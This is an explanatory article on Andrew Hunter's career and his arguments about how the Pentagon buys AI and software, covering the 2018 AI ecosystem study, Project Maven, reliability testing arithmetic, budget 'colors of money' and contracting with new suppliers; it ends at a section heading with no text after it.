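# Andrew Hunter on AI, National Security and the Defense Industry

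## Who is Andrew Hunter, and how does the Pentagon buy technology?

Andrew P. Hunter is an American defense official and analyst who ran acquisition for the Air Force from February 2022 to January 2025. He argues that the Pentagon's success with artificial intelligence (AI) depends less on algorithms than on having people who can manage AI, the data it needs, a way to test it, purchasing rules that suit software, and suppliers willing to sell to the military.

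Hunter, Sheppard and colleagues developed the argument in 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. They warned that enthusiasm for the technology had obscured the work of building these supports, which they named the AI ecosystem. It is an acquisition specialist's argument, and Hunter has spent nearly all of his working life on acquisition. The term covers more than purchasing. *Defense Acquisitions* (Schwartz, 2014) includes everything from design and engineering to testing, deployment, upkeep and disposal.

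### A career in acquisition

Hunter went to work in the House of Representatives in 1994, the year he graduated from Harvard, and stayed for 17 years. He handled military legislation for Representative John Spratt and defense appropriations for Representative Norm Dicks. From 2005 to 2011 he worked on the professional staff of the House Armed Services Committee. According to the White House's *President Biden Announces Seven Key Nominations* (2021), he led the committee's policy staff and covered acquisition policy, export controls and the defense industrial base, the companies and supply chains that make and maintain military equipment.

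In 2011 he moved to the Pentagon as chief of staff to Ashton Carter and then to Frank Kendall, who successively held the department's top acquisition job. (Kendall later became secretary of the Air Force, and so Hunter's boss again.) Hunter next directed the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, an office that finds equipment for troops whose needs cannot wait for the ordinary process. In 2014, as part of the effort to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, the cell put an Army system for neutralizing such weapons aboard a Navy ship, which nobody had done before. Hunter said at the time that adapting existing systems to new uses was "the way rapid acquisition works," according to NCMA's *We’re Going to be Learning Forever*, a 2022 interview with him for contracting professionals. He also credited frequent meetings between the people who write requirements, the people who write budgets, the buyers and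 the users. The ship job required organization rather than new invention, and Hunter's later writing on AI starts from much the same idea.

He joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in November 2014 and directed its Defense-Industrial Initiatives Group. The group produced the 2018 AI study. It also produced *Acquisition of Software-Defined Hardware-Based Adaptable Systems* (2019), a study by Hunter, Moore and McQuade of equipment that has several functions and that engineers keep modifying after delivery.

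President Biden announced Hunter's nomination to the Air Force post on July 16, 2021. At his hearing that October, Hunter told senators that he had spent more than 25 years working on and in the acquisition system, and he listed software among his priorities (*Opening Statement of Andrew Philip Hunter*, 2021). The Senate confirmed him by voice vote in early February 2022 (DefenseScoop, *Senate confirms Andrew Hunter as Air Force acquisition chief*), and he took the oath on February 7, so Air Force decisions made in 2021 were not his. Breaking Defense's *Air Force’s outgoing acquisition chief on NGAS, CCA and his biggest regrets* (2025) wrongly puts him in office in 2021, as does the career list at the end of his official U.S. Air Force biography, although the biography's opening paragraph has the right date.

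The post made Hunter the service acquisition executive, the civilian official responsible for all of one military service's acquisition programs. He oversaw more than 550 programs. Air Force Reserve Command's *Hunter swears in as Air Force acquisition lead* put their annual budget at more than $54 billion when he started, and by late 2023 the Air Force figure was more than $60 billion. Until mid-April 2022 he also filled in as under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment. In May he handed the Space Force's programs to a separate acquisition chief, as Congress had required. The Roosevelt Group's *The Honorable Andrew Hunter* gives the exact dates of both changes.

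In his written replies to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Andrew Hunter*, Hunter described the job as enforcing the acquisition rules, leading the acquisition workforce, managing the science and technology program, and deciding whether programs delegated to him could move from one phase to the next. He had to agree on requirements with the service's military chiefs and on funding with its budget officials, and Congress had to appropriate the money. The under secretary of defense made the largest decisions on the B-21 bomber. A service acquisition executive may therefore be unable to buy a promising AI tool even if he supports it.

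### One AI tool, from requirement to fielding

The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, buys technology through three linked processes. According to the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, the requirements process identifies a gap in what the forces need, the acquisition process fills it by managing programs that produce equipment, and the budget process pays for them. An invented example shows where these processes fail to connect.

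Suppose Air Force analysts receive more radar images than they can examine, and a start-up with 40 employees has software that marks probable missile launchers in the images.

Somebody must first write a requirement that states what share of launchers the tool must find, how many false alarms the analysts will tolerate, and which classified networks it must run on. Hunter told the Senate that this work depends on continuing contact with identifiable units that represent the users. Many requirements used to go up through several tiers of a joint system to a council of senior generals and admirals, but the Pentagon abolished that system in 2025. Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025) explains that the council now ranks a short list of key operational problems and leaves most requirements to the services. The Air Force could therefore probably approve this requirement itself.

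Meanwhile the start-up builds a prototype with a modest amount of research money. It might do so under an "other transaction," an agreement outside the standard federal contracting rules that has fewer barriers for companies new to defense. In the spring of 2027 the software does well on a set of old images, and the analysts want it.

Now the Air Force has to ask for money to buy the tool in quantity and keep it running. The budget cycle typically begins more than two years before the year the department spends the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A cycle that begins in spring 2027 would cover fiscal year 2030, which starts in October 2029. A determined official may find leftover research funds or add the tool to an earlier request, but the start-up cannot count on either.

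The request must also name the right account. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $142.0 billion for research, development, test and evaluation and $153.3 billion for procurement, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Procurement money buys capital assets; the CRS *Defense Primer* (2026) on procurement gives a fighter jet and a submarine as examples. Software that its makers retrain every month does not clearly belong in either account.

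If the request succeeds, the tool becomes a program of record, which is an acquisition effort with an approved requirement and its own place in the budget. A program office can then award a contract for the full system. According to the Congressional Research Service, in the traditional sequence for hardware, a decision called Milestone B starts engineering and manufacturing development, and Milestone C starts production and deployment. The service acquisition executive or a delegate decides whether to approve each milestone.

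Developmental testers check whether the software meets its specification, while operational testers check whether it helps analysts do their job better in realistic conditions, such as with camouflage nets over the launchers and a radar the developers never saw. AI makes both kinds of testing harder because each retraining in effect produces a new version, and the old version's scores may not carry over. Hunter told the Senate in 2021 that AI and autonomous systems might soon require more investment in test capability. He also valued testers because they can signal when the department should drop a program.

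The last step is fielding. Technicians install the tool, analysts learn to use it, and the company keeps correcting it as the adversary changes its decoys. This work could count as upkeep, production or further development. The three are normally funded with different kinds of money, but with software "it's often all one thing," Hunter said in the NCMA interview.

### The valley of death

The start-up runs into trouble between its successful prototype and the first program money, a gap that people in the field call the valley of death. In the example, the gap lasts about two and a half years. The company has to pay 40 people during that time, and the Air Force cannot promise to buy the product, no matter how much its analysts like it. A large contractor can keep a team together on income from other programs, but a small one may lose its engineers or its investors while its software ages.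 In his answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hunter called the gap historically hard to cross and named the lengthy budget process as one cause. He wanted more adaptable planning, and authority to act on a new technology when it appears. Those changes would not save every prototype, nor should they. Some fail because no unit wanted them enough to give up anything else, and a faster budget process would only make that clear sooner.

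A cycle of years makes more sense for aircraft. They take a long time to design, suppliers will not invest in tooling without some confidence in future orders, and the airframe may serve for decades, so changing plans is expensive. Hunter said the department plans 10 to 20 years ahead, whereas a software buyer may see six months or a year ahead before "the crystal ball gets a little foggy." The radar tool, arriving in fiscal 2030, would be based on a description written in 2027. Hunter said the Air Force should be able to upgrade software regularly "in weeks and months, not years."

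Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), supports much of this diagnosis and complicates the rest. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the expected time for a major program to deliver a first usable capability at more than 12 years. It also finds that the budget process makes officials secure long-range funding before they understand whether a program's technology, design, money and schedule fit together. The budget calendar that keeps start-ups waiting for money therefore also gives officials a reason to commit too much to large programs too early. In April 2026, the Space Force canceled one large program, a new ground control system for GPS satellites that consisted mostly of software, after more than 13 years of development and more than $7 billion.

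By contrast, the successful companies that GAO studied reconsider a product's business case at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated a design for a minimum version that customers would value. GAO recommends this approach for all kinds of weapons and criticizes the Pentagon for treating it as mainly a software method. If GAO is right, the difference between aircraft and software is one of degree, and long cycles harm hardware too.

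The Pentagon has begun to change the arrangement. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the existing program executive offices. Lopez's *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (2026) reports that program managers will answer directly to these executives. Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* notes that the executives will have the power to move funds and trade one requirement against another, and that the services have two years to make the change. Eglin Air Force Base's *DAF puts acquisition on wartime footing* describes the Air Force's first steps. In the radar example, an executive could perhaps take money from a slower program to keep the start-up going until its own budget line arrived. However, the Congressional Research Service's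 *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) notes that analysts disagree about whether more than a decade of earlier reforms achieved much.

### Who has paid for the work

Hunter has financial ties to the industry he writes about. Thales USA, the American arm of a French defense and electronics group, funded the 2018 AI study. Northrop Grumman, one of the largest American weapons makers, supported the 2019 study of adaptable systems. Hunter now runs a consultancy, Pax Per Consortia Strategies, and remains a non-resident senior adviser at CSIS. Capstone's *Andrew P. Hunter* lists him as a senior adviser there too. Capstone says in *We Predict Policy, Quantify Impact, and Create Strategy* that it advises private equity firms, hedge funds and companies on how policy affects their investments, and that it does not lobby. He is also a senior adviser at The Roosevelt Group (2025), which calls itself a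 government affairs and strategic advocacy firm.

None of this shows that he is wrong. The length of the budget cycle is documented, and GAO, which has nothing to sell to the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the delays. Sponsorship more plausibly affects which questions get studied, since a company that builds complicated hardware full of software has an obvious interest in research on how the Pentagon could buy it more easily. Readers have the most reason to consider his interests when he is making a judgment on thin evidence, for instance about how much the government should spend or which suppliers it needs. Even then, his advice has not simply served his sponsors. In office he favored government-owned interfaces between components, partly so that the Air Force would not depend on a single supplier, and established contractors have the most to lose from that. His biographies at CSIS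 and Capstone do not name his consulting clients, so readers cannot compare what he recommends today with who is paying him.

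## What did the 2018 report mean by an "AI ecosystem", and has it held up?

Hunter directed the 2018 study of the AI ecosystem, meaning the supports around an algorithm, and worked on it with Lindsey Sheppard, Robert Karlen and Leonardo Balieiro. They wrote it during a boom in machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. Earlier AI had mostly followed rules that programmers wrote. Two earlier AI booms had ended when disappointed sponsors stopped paying, according to *Nurturing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article about the study from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

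The argument starts from Hunter and colleagues' claim that AI was "highly problem-specific and context-dependent," and that progress in one field was very hard to carry into another, even a closely related one. IBM's Watson illustrates this. It had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but researchers who worked with it reported that people had to prepare a great deal of data before it could contribute to anything else. Hunter said he struggled to know whether "Watson" referred to one algorithm, a suite of them, or a suite with humans.

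If success does not carry over from one use to another, the Pentagon cannot buy AI once and use it everywhere. Each use needs people who know the job, data from that job, and evidence that the tool works on it. A program that finds trucks in drone video does not help a depot predict which helicopter parts will fail, because the depot's records, its experts, and the mistakes it most needs to avoid are all different.

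Most organizations had not invested in these supports. CSIS's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, the project page for the study, called them "woefully underinvested" and described the shortfall as a debt that organizations would have to pay up front. This amounts to a prediction that without that investment, an organization's AI will not work or nobody will use it.

### The parts of the ecosystem

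The team emphasized people most. They wanted staff with both technical training and knowledge of the mission, and managers who would let users experiment and tolerate poor early results. They also asked the government to reform its hiring rules and speed up security clearances. Sheppard returned to the subject in her own article for The Hill, *AI is a national security priority*, noting that the Air Force had begun to offer skilled coders incentive pay, as it does for foreign-language skills.

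In the 2018 report, "digital capability" meant being able to capture, store, combine and use data. For the hypothetical radar tool in the previous section, somebody would have to keep the old images in a usable format, mark the launchers in them, and send new images to the software over a shared network. Little of this work looks like AI. In its list of the report's findings, Thales calls it paying down "tech debt," the engineers' term for the extra work that earlier shortcuts create later.

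According to Hunter's team, trust has to cover the algorithm, the data and the outcome. Erin Hawley of the software company DataRobot, one of Hunter's fellow panelists at the report's launch, suggested using past decisions on security clearances to predict which new applicants would get one. Even an algorithm that did this perfectly could cause harm, because any unfairness in the old decisions would pass into the new ones. Hunter's team also wanted users to understand how an enemy could fool a system, and wanted whole organizations, rather than a specialist office, to take responsibility for cybersecurity. The team concluded that how much transparency a system needs depends on what it is for, and did not demand that every system be explainable.

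The remaining part was investment and policy. The team wanted ethical standards for the use of AI, public money for early research that companies would not fund, and cooperation with allies, starting with those that already shared equipment and data agreements with the United States. They also wanted new budget rules for software and a wider range of suppliers.

The list is so broad that someone could blame the ecosystem for almost any failed AI project, which makes the theory hard to refute. The debt claim is easier to test, and the Pentagon's best-known AI project is a reasonable test case.

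### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to drone video, among other things. The software looks for objects such as vehicles and people, and directs analysts to whatever seems unusual. Sheppard used Maven as her example of an early success, and wrote that it worked because the department already had a trove of data when image recognition became good enough to use it. By her account, Maven fits the theory because the part of the ecosystem that costs most to build existed before the project started.

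Project Maven's first field trial in Somalia went badly, according to Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a book on the project. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the algorithms connected poorly with the older systems at the base. They processed each frame of video separately, so their markings flickered on and off, and they marked nearly everything. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software.

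The project team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them. Together they adjusted details such as whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Eventually the software spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed, and some of the doubters changed their minds. But Manson said the software stayed "extremely shonky for years after that."

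Maven had the data and still failed with its first users. It lacked connections to existing systems, people who could fit the tool to the work, and any reason for analysts to trust it. That supports the ecosystem argument better than Sheppard's own summary did. It gives less support to the idea of filling these gaps first, because the team discovered them by putting a bad product in front of analysts and could hardly have listed them all beforehand. The 2018 study allows for this in its advice on people, which assumes that users will learn from disappointing early versions, but that advice fits awkwardly with the study's idea of a debt to settle first.

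Later work on Maven focused heavily on data. Google decided not to renew its contract after employee protests. The software company Palantir built what became the Maven Smart System, which brings many intelligence feeds together on one display. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) counts the system's adoption by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps among the Pentagon's successes with commercial technology.

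### Data in separate vaults

Most military uses of AI do not start with a large collection of data like Maven's. The data may exist, but it is spread across organizations with different security rules. Hunter told INFORMS that AI training needs "much more openness and sharing," and that the United States "may be on the wrong side of the openness issue." He said the Chinese government owns all the data and can combine it freely within its own controls. Americans protect privacy and confidentiality more, he said, although American companies gather an astonishing amount of personal data.

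Hunter's point about American agencies is convincing. If one agency holds images of launchers in deserts and another holds images of launchers in forests, a model trained on only one set will probably do badly on the other. His comparison with China is weaker. He offered no evidence on how well Chinese agencies share data in practice, and a state can own records that its offices still keep in incompatible formats. Large amounts of consumer data also wouldn't teach a model much about camouflaged missiles. Pooling secrets adds risk too, because one spy or intruder could then take more of them. Sheppard wrote of "balancing security and access," and agencies would still have to do that however much they spent on databases.

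Classification now limits computing as well as sharing. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September 2026 that the department cannot use commercial data centers to train models on classified data (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department has asked Congress to fund a program, AI Arsenal, under which contractors would run government-owned data centers. The 2018 list of components has no separate entry for computing power, but a list drawn up today would need one.

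### How many tests are enough?

Even with the people, data and computers in place, the Pentagon has to find out whether the tool is reliable. David Sparrow, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses who spoke at the launch with Hunter, used artillery to explain why this is difficult. He said an army that wants shells to fail less than once in 10 million shots cannot test a hundred million of them.

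The arithmetic is worth doing. Call the chance that a single shell fails *p*, and assume that each shot is independent of the others. The chance that *n* shells in a row all work is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a run so long that shells with a failure rate of *p* would get through it without a failure no more than 5% of the time:

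(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Solving for *n* gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is very close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. For one failure in 10 million, that means about 30 million shots without a failure. A gun firing every ten seconds, day and night, would need nine and a half years. If one shell failed, the total would rise to about 47 million. A more affordable run of 1,000 perfect shots would support only the claim that fewer than about one shell in 330 fails.

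Armies do buy reliable shells, so they must have another way of knowing that the shells are reliable. Sparrow said they rely on theory. Because engineers understand why shells fail, they can work out which conditions would strain a shell most and test it under those conditions. A few hundred shots at extreme temperatures may teach them more than a million on a mild day. "We don't have a theory like that for AI," he said.

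Machine learning is harder to test. Engineers can reasonably assume that a shell that works at 20 degrees and at 30 degrees will also work at 25, but they can't make that kind of assumption about an image classifier. Sheppard pointed to many cases in which slightly distorted images had fooled classifiers, so a good score on a thousand pictures is weak evidence about the next one, even if it looks almost the same to a person as a picture already tested. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use. In war, an enemy looks for conditions the testers missed and can repeat any trick that works reliably, so failures are no longer rare and independent.

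Sparrow compared the output of these systems to hunches, and he suspected that many of the faults lie in the training data rather than in the algorithm, where a programmer might find them. Tests must also often cover a person and a machine working together. An analyst who has come to rely on the software may miss the same things it does, and testing either one alone would not reveal that weakness.

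Even the choice of measure can mislead. If ten images out of 10,000 contain a launcher, a program that labels every image "no launcher" is right 99.9% of the time but finds none of the launchers. Ryan Lewis, who ran a laboratory working on satellite imagery and also spoke at the launch, said choosing a suitable measure matters as much as building the model.

AI can still be tested for some purposes. If a 1% error rate is acceptable because an analyst checks each result, 299 trials without an error are enough by the same formula. The team's view that the need for transparency depends on the application can be extended to testing, since a tool that sorts images for an analyst needs much less proof than one that releases a weapon. For harder cases, Sparrow wanted "a much more aggressive experimentation program," which would help developers improve a system while they learned where it fails.

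Hunter took a similar position in his 2021 answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, where he called rigorous independent testing one of the department's most critical capabilities. He wrote that the extra investment in testing he foresaw would "foster the development" of AI, which suggests he saw testing as part of building AI, while many officials see it only as a hurdle at the end. But he promised only to review the Air Force's test capabilities and named no sum. When the committee asked in what circumstances the military might properly buy equipment that had not passed operational testing, he praised testing and did not describe any. Hunter's published concern about AI is reliability, rather than alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals that people intend) or catastrophic risk.

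### The argument in 2026

General-purpose models have weakened the premise that progress on one AI problem does not transfer to another. One large language model can draft a memo, translate a captured letter and write code. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI service, has reached 1.5 million users. Maven now uses language models alongside image recognition, as Manson told Hendrix. The 2018 description of AI as highly problem-specific was fair when the team wrote it but is now badly out of date. Hunter had allowed for such a change in 2019, when he said, "We shouldn't limit our imaginations to the way machine learning is done today."

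Evidence of a model's reliability, unlike the model itself, is still specific to each use. Testers who show that a model summarizes maintenance logs accurately have learned very little about whether it can identify a target. A model that can attempt more kinds of task also needs more testing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review, lists 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February. Those that GAO examined included target recognition and agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The old argument therefore still holds in a narrower form. Each use no longer needs its own model, but it still needs access to the right data and its own evidence that the model is reliable.

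Adoption has moved faster than the debt theory would suggest. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that in May 2024 the Pentagon planned to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. Mazol put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and at more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. The Marine Corps widened its access on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The system has also expanded well beyond video, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported that it has replaced "six,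 eight, ten" older data systems.

Stanley also credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Those figures are evidence of heavy use and speed, but they don't measure how often the software pointed to the wrong thing or how often a person caught the mistake. Manson also pointed out that the pace of the strikes was not necessarily due to AI.

Data still limits what the system can do. Stanley told the September conference that the department is "really good" at tactical uses and not good at "understanding the entire data architecture," meaning connecting supply records from the manufacturer to the front. His admission is more credible because he has every reason to praise Maven. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, an Air Force acquisition officer, made a similar point about office work in *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, a panel discussion held by the Air &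 Space Forces Association. He said AI agents could be a great help with acquisition documents and reports, but that the underlying trouble was "a data and data access problem."

The evidence on skills is thinner. RAND has urged the Air Force to treat AI skills as a readiness issue in critical career fields and to build them through a series of short certificates, according to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, also gives priority to people and warns that the service has trouble keeping them. These are recommendations by informed outsiders, and they do not measure how many projects stall for lack of trained staff. GenAI.mil has 1.5 million users, so a shortage of experts is plainly not stopping ordinary use, though it may well affect the quality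 of that use.

The 2018 prediction did worst on assurance, where gaps have held the Pentagon back least. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. The office belongs to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November, as Newsroom America reported. GAO recommended that the office address the staffing gap and clarify roles in the forum meant to resolve problems with responsible AI. Program offices and test centers do much of the actual testing, so the empty posts do not prove that the systems are bad. But a department that doubled Maven's users within nine months was clearly not waiting for its overseers. Hunter's team had expected gaps in assurance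 to keep AI out of use. They did not, and may instead have left the Pentagon using AI whose failure rates nobody knows.

Agents that act in combat may be different, because a pilot can refuse to rely on one. Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Barrett (2026) reports in *‘It’s not science fiction’* that Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, told a September conference that trust is crucial when an airman has only seconds to respond. Hiatt has a product to sell, and nobody in this debate has offered a survey of what airmen think, so the claim that distrust is holding agents back is plausible but unmeasured.

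A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks gives the most concrete reason to expect trouble. An autonomous wingman might save a pilot's life by distracting an enemy, but the same agent might cause a collision with a friendly aircraft. The commentary calls for a manual that tells operators how to judge an agent's behavior on a given mission and where their own responsibility for it ends. Without one, operators would have no reason to trust these systems. It also objects to guidance that treats any unexpected behavior as an error, since such behavior may be what makes the agent useful. This makes Sparrow's problem harder, because everyone can agree on when a shell has failed, but testers cannot count an agent's failures until the Air Force has decided which unexpected behaviors it wants.

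## What did Hunter want to change in how the Pentagon buys software and from whom?

If the Air Force can learn what it wants from a combat agent only by using it, engineers will have to rewrite the agent's software many times after the first delivery, and each rewrite will need funding. According to a list of its conclusions published by INFORMS, the 2018 report recommended that the government change how it budgets for software so that developers can keep revising it. It also recommended that the government "spread bets" across small and medium-sized data science firms as well as the technology and defense giants. Hunter's team reasoned that AI was so new, and so tied to particular problems, that nobody could know where the breakthroughs would come from.

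That reasoning now holds only in part. Few small firms can afford to train a large general-purpose model, so the Pentagon has to get those from rich companies. Fitting a model to radar images or repair records costs far less, and a start-up may still do it better than a large company. Spreading money among several companies also keeps the Pentagon from depending on one supplier, whoever makes the breakthroughs.

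A small firm that wins one of these bets can still run out of money in the "valley of death" between a prototype and a production contract. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief who testified beside Hunter in 2020, wanted bridge funding for companies that win prototype competitions, according to the hearing transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense's Role in Competing with China* (2020).

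### The 2019 study of adaptable systems

Hunter, Moore and McQuade worked out the budgeting problem in their study of adaptable systems. Their civilian example of such a system is the smartphone. In his slides for the study, Hunter set the upgrade cycle at less than two years. Adaptable systems matter for AI because the military can update a radar already in service with a new algorithm instead of waiting for the next radar.

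In CSIS's *The Change We Need*, a shorter paper from March 2019, McQuade and Hunter complained that critics attack how the Pentagon buys but seldom ask what it buys, even though a faster process might only deliver the wrong systems sooner.

The study's examples of adaptable systems include electronic warfare pods. A hypothetical pod hangs under a fighter's wing and detects and jams enemy radars. Its antennas stay the same for years, while its software controls which signals it recognizes and what it transmits. In March an enemy radar starts using an unfamiliar signal, and the engineers think they can write a countermeasure in six weeks.

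The pod's requirement lists the threats expected when it was written years ago, and the new signal is not among them. Somebody must therefore justify a new upgrade, which is slow and costly because the process was designed for few upgrades. The milestone reviews also fit badly because they are designed for a program that develops its product, then manufactures it, then maintains it, and the pod program is doing all three at once.

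Next, the program manager has to find the right "color" of money, the officials' term for separate budget accounts. Money for writing the countermeasure comes from research and development. If the countermeasure needs a faster processor, money for fitting one to pods on the assembly line comes from procurement, while money for fixing pods already with squadrons may come from operation and maintenance. The manager can budget for all three, but has to guess the split years ahead and move money between accounts when the guess is wrong. If the pod can also work as a radio, funding it is harder still, because separate offices with separate budgets buy communications and electronic warfare equipment.

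The wait for new money can be longer than in the radar example. Hunter said in Acquisition Talk's *Andrew Hunter on software-defined, hardware-based adaptable systems* (2019) that an official with an idea in 2019 would probably hear that fiscal 2023 was a realistic date for funding. He thought the system started to break down when upgrades came every two years or more often.

Cost reporting adds a stranger problem. Large programs use earned value management, which divides the planned work into packages and credits the contractor with a package's budgeted cost when it is finished. Suppose the pod's plan has 100 packages at $1 million each, with 50 due by June. By June the team has spent $50 million and finished 50 packages, but 20 of those were for the countermeasure and were never in the plan. Only 30 count:

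Schedule score = value earned / value planned = 30 / 50 = 0.6

Cost score = value earned / money spent = 30 / 50 = 0.6

A score of 1 means the program is on plan. The pod program appears late and over budget, although the team worked at the expected speed and cost and dealt with the most urgent threat. Managers can add the new packages to the plan, but if they do so every month, they are only comparing the team's work with last month's plan. Hunter said on the podcast that the method treats the baseline as "the correct answer to the problem." But a contractor with no baseline could describe any delay as adaptation. The study criticizes the measure in more detail than it describes a replacement.

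Hunter and colleagues proposed remedies for most of these obstacles:

- Open interfaces between components, so that another company could supply the countermeasure or a new processor without redesigning the pod.
- Testing by pilots and other users during development, instead of a separate test phase at the end.
- More flexible money. They favored looser boundaries between the colors, and pointed to a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, for a single appropriation covering all software work.
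- A narrower definition of a "new start," meaning work that needs fresh approval before anyone can spend money on it.
- Research funds outside the largest programs, for components that several systems might use.
- Contracts that let the government add and drop work, and talks with industry before officials settle the detailed requirements.

They also wanted a separate "lane" for adaptable systems, in which managers would use these methods by default and have to justify using the traditional ones. They wrote that the tools already existed and did not necessarily need new legal authority, and that the difficulty was in combining them. That is too optimistic about funding, since only Congress can create a new kind of appropriation.

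The study relies on a handful of cases. The best is an Air Force relay called BACN, which translates between incompatible radios and data links. The Air Force received four of them within 16 months, but that figure comes from Northrop Grumman, which makes BACN and also paid for the study. The worst is the Joint Tactical Radio System, whose developers did not let users try it for 13 years. It had an open architecture from the start, so open interfaces alone are not enough when a program attempts too much with immature technology. Hunter's slides also included the GPS ground system that the Space Force canceled in 2026.

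### China and commercial suppliers

In January 2020, Hunter gave the House Armed Services Committee a strategic reason for these changes. He wrote in *DOD’s Role in Competing with China* (Hunter, 2020) that perhaps the most critical job of defense acquisition was to build a strong connection to commercial technology companies. He placed AI among the fields in which civilian research may lead but hard military problems remain, and he thought the Pentagon could contribute most by improving how people test AI. He also expected China to pull ahead in some technologies, so the United States would need equipment it could upgrade quickly to catch up.

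Hunter did not think China had found a better way to run weapons programs. An unpublished CSIS assessment suggested that China and the United States take about equally long to develop major systems. He attributed China's progress to growing budgets, lower costs, stolen and copied designs, and strong commercial industries such as shipbuilding and electronics. According to a Breaking Defense commentary from about the same time, however, China has few of the Pentagon's process problems.

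If Hunter is right, cutting procedures would leave most of China's advantages in place, and access to commercial industry would matter more. But the assessment is unpublished, so readers cannot check it, and similar timelines for ships and missiles are poor evidence about software.

China's policy of military-civil fusion requires technology companies to support the country's armed forces. Hunter told the committee that China was partly copying the United States, where Boeing builds both airliners and military aircraft. He said the United States had difficulty with companies that had not worked closely with the Pentagon before. He called Google's withdrawal from Project Maven a real warning but thought that technology companies were becoming more willing overall to work with the Pentagon. He was less happy with the Pentagon's spending. Its investment accounts had grown for three years, but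 most of the growth had gone to existing production lines and prototypes, with modest sums for new technologies such as AI.

At the hearing he also said that software budgets are settled long before a team knows which features matter most. A team may have 20 possible features, of which five will turn out to be critical, and it finds out which five when it starts writing code. Representative Mac Thornberry asked what Congress could do that year. Hunter liked the idea of a dedicated software fund but expected it to be difficult, so he recommended loosening the line between research and procurement money and clarifying what counts as a new start. He said there were 15 definitions of a new start and that officials tended to follow the most cautious one. He also warned that a new cybersecurity certification, which he supported in principle, might drive commercial companies out of the supply chain.

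Hunter asked the committee to track the Pentagon's "engagement" with universities and technology companies, among other measures. Engagement is a weak measure because a start-up can attend industry days and win prototype contracts without selling anything that troops use. Counting new companies whose products reach regular service would be more informative.

### New suppliers and fixed prices

By 2021 Hunter was warning the Senate Armed Services Committee of a "long-term decline" in the dynamism of the defense industry, measured by how many new suppliers enter it and advance. He wanted to give newcomers more opportunities, partly so that the Air Force would not have to depend on a single supplier. Upgrading software in weeks and months, as he wanted, would help because other companies could compete for each upgrade. Existing suppliers could lose their place as a result, and according to the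 2019 study, large contractors may earn less when a design keeps changing.

The type of contract affects who will accept that uncertainty. Under a fixed-price contract, the company receives an agreed sum whatever the work costs. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the allowable costs and usually a fee. Hunter told the senators that a fixed price suits development only when a program is mature enough and its risk low enough, "which is rare." The 2019 study had raised a different objection, that a fixed price gives both sides a strong incentive to stick to the original terms, which makes it hard to add the countermeasure that the pod now needs.

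Hunter was somewhat less critical of fixed-price contracts when he left office. In his January 2025 interview with Breaking Defense, he said they had achieved some cost control, but that the Air Force had lost direct control over when equipment arrived. Boeing's 2018 contract for the T-7A training jet had included ten production lots at fixed prices. He said that probably seemed reasonable after a decade of low inflation, but was now "probably too much risk for anyone to take." He still thought the Air Force could use large fixed-price contracts if it prepared properly for the move from development to production.

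These positions are compatible because in 2021 he was talking about inventing something at a fixed price, and in 2025 mostly about how long a manufacturer can keep a price fixed. For AI, a fixed annual fee is sensible for translation software that already works, but a fixed price is much riskier for a combat agent that nobody has built, because the Air Force may learn that it needs something else before the seller delivers what the contract describes.

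Taxpayers have a good argument against flexible contracts. Boeing lost billions of dollars on fixed-price development, and the government would have paid much of that under cost reimbursement. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) concludes that the costliest weapon programs have wasted billions since 1990, often without delivering anything usable. A flexible contract also needs a buyer who can tell a useful change from poor work, and the 2019 study itself found the Pentagon short of people with that expertise.

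### Should the Pentagon scrap its rulebook?

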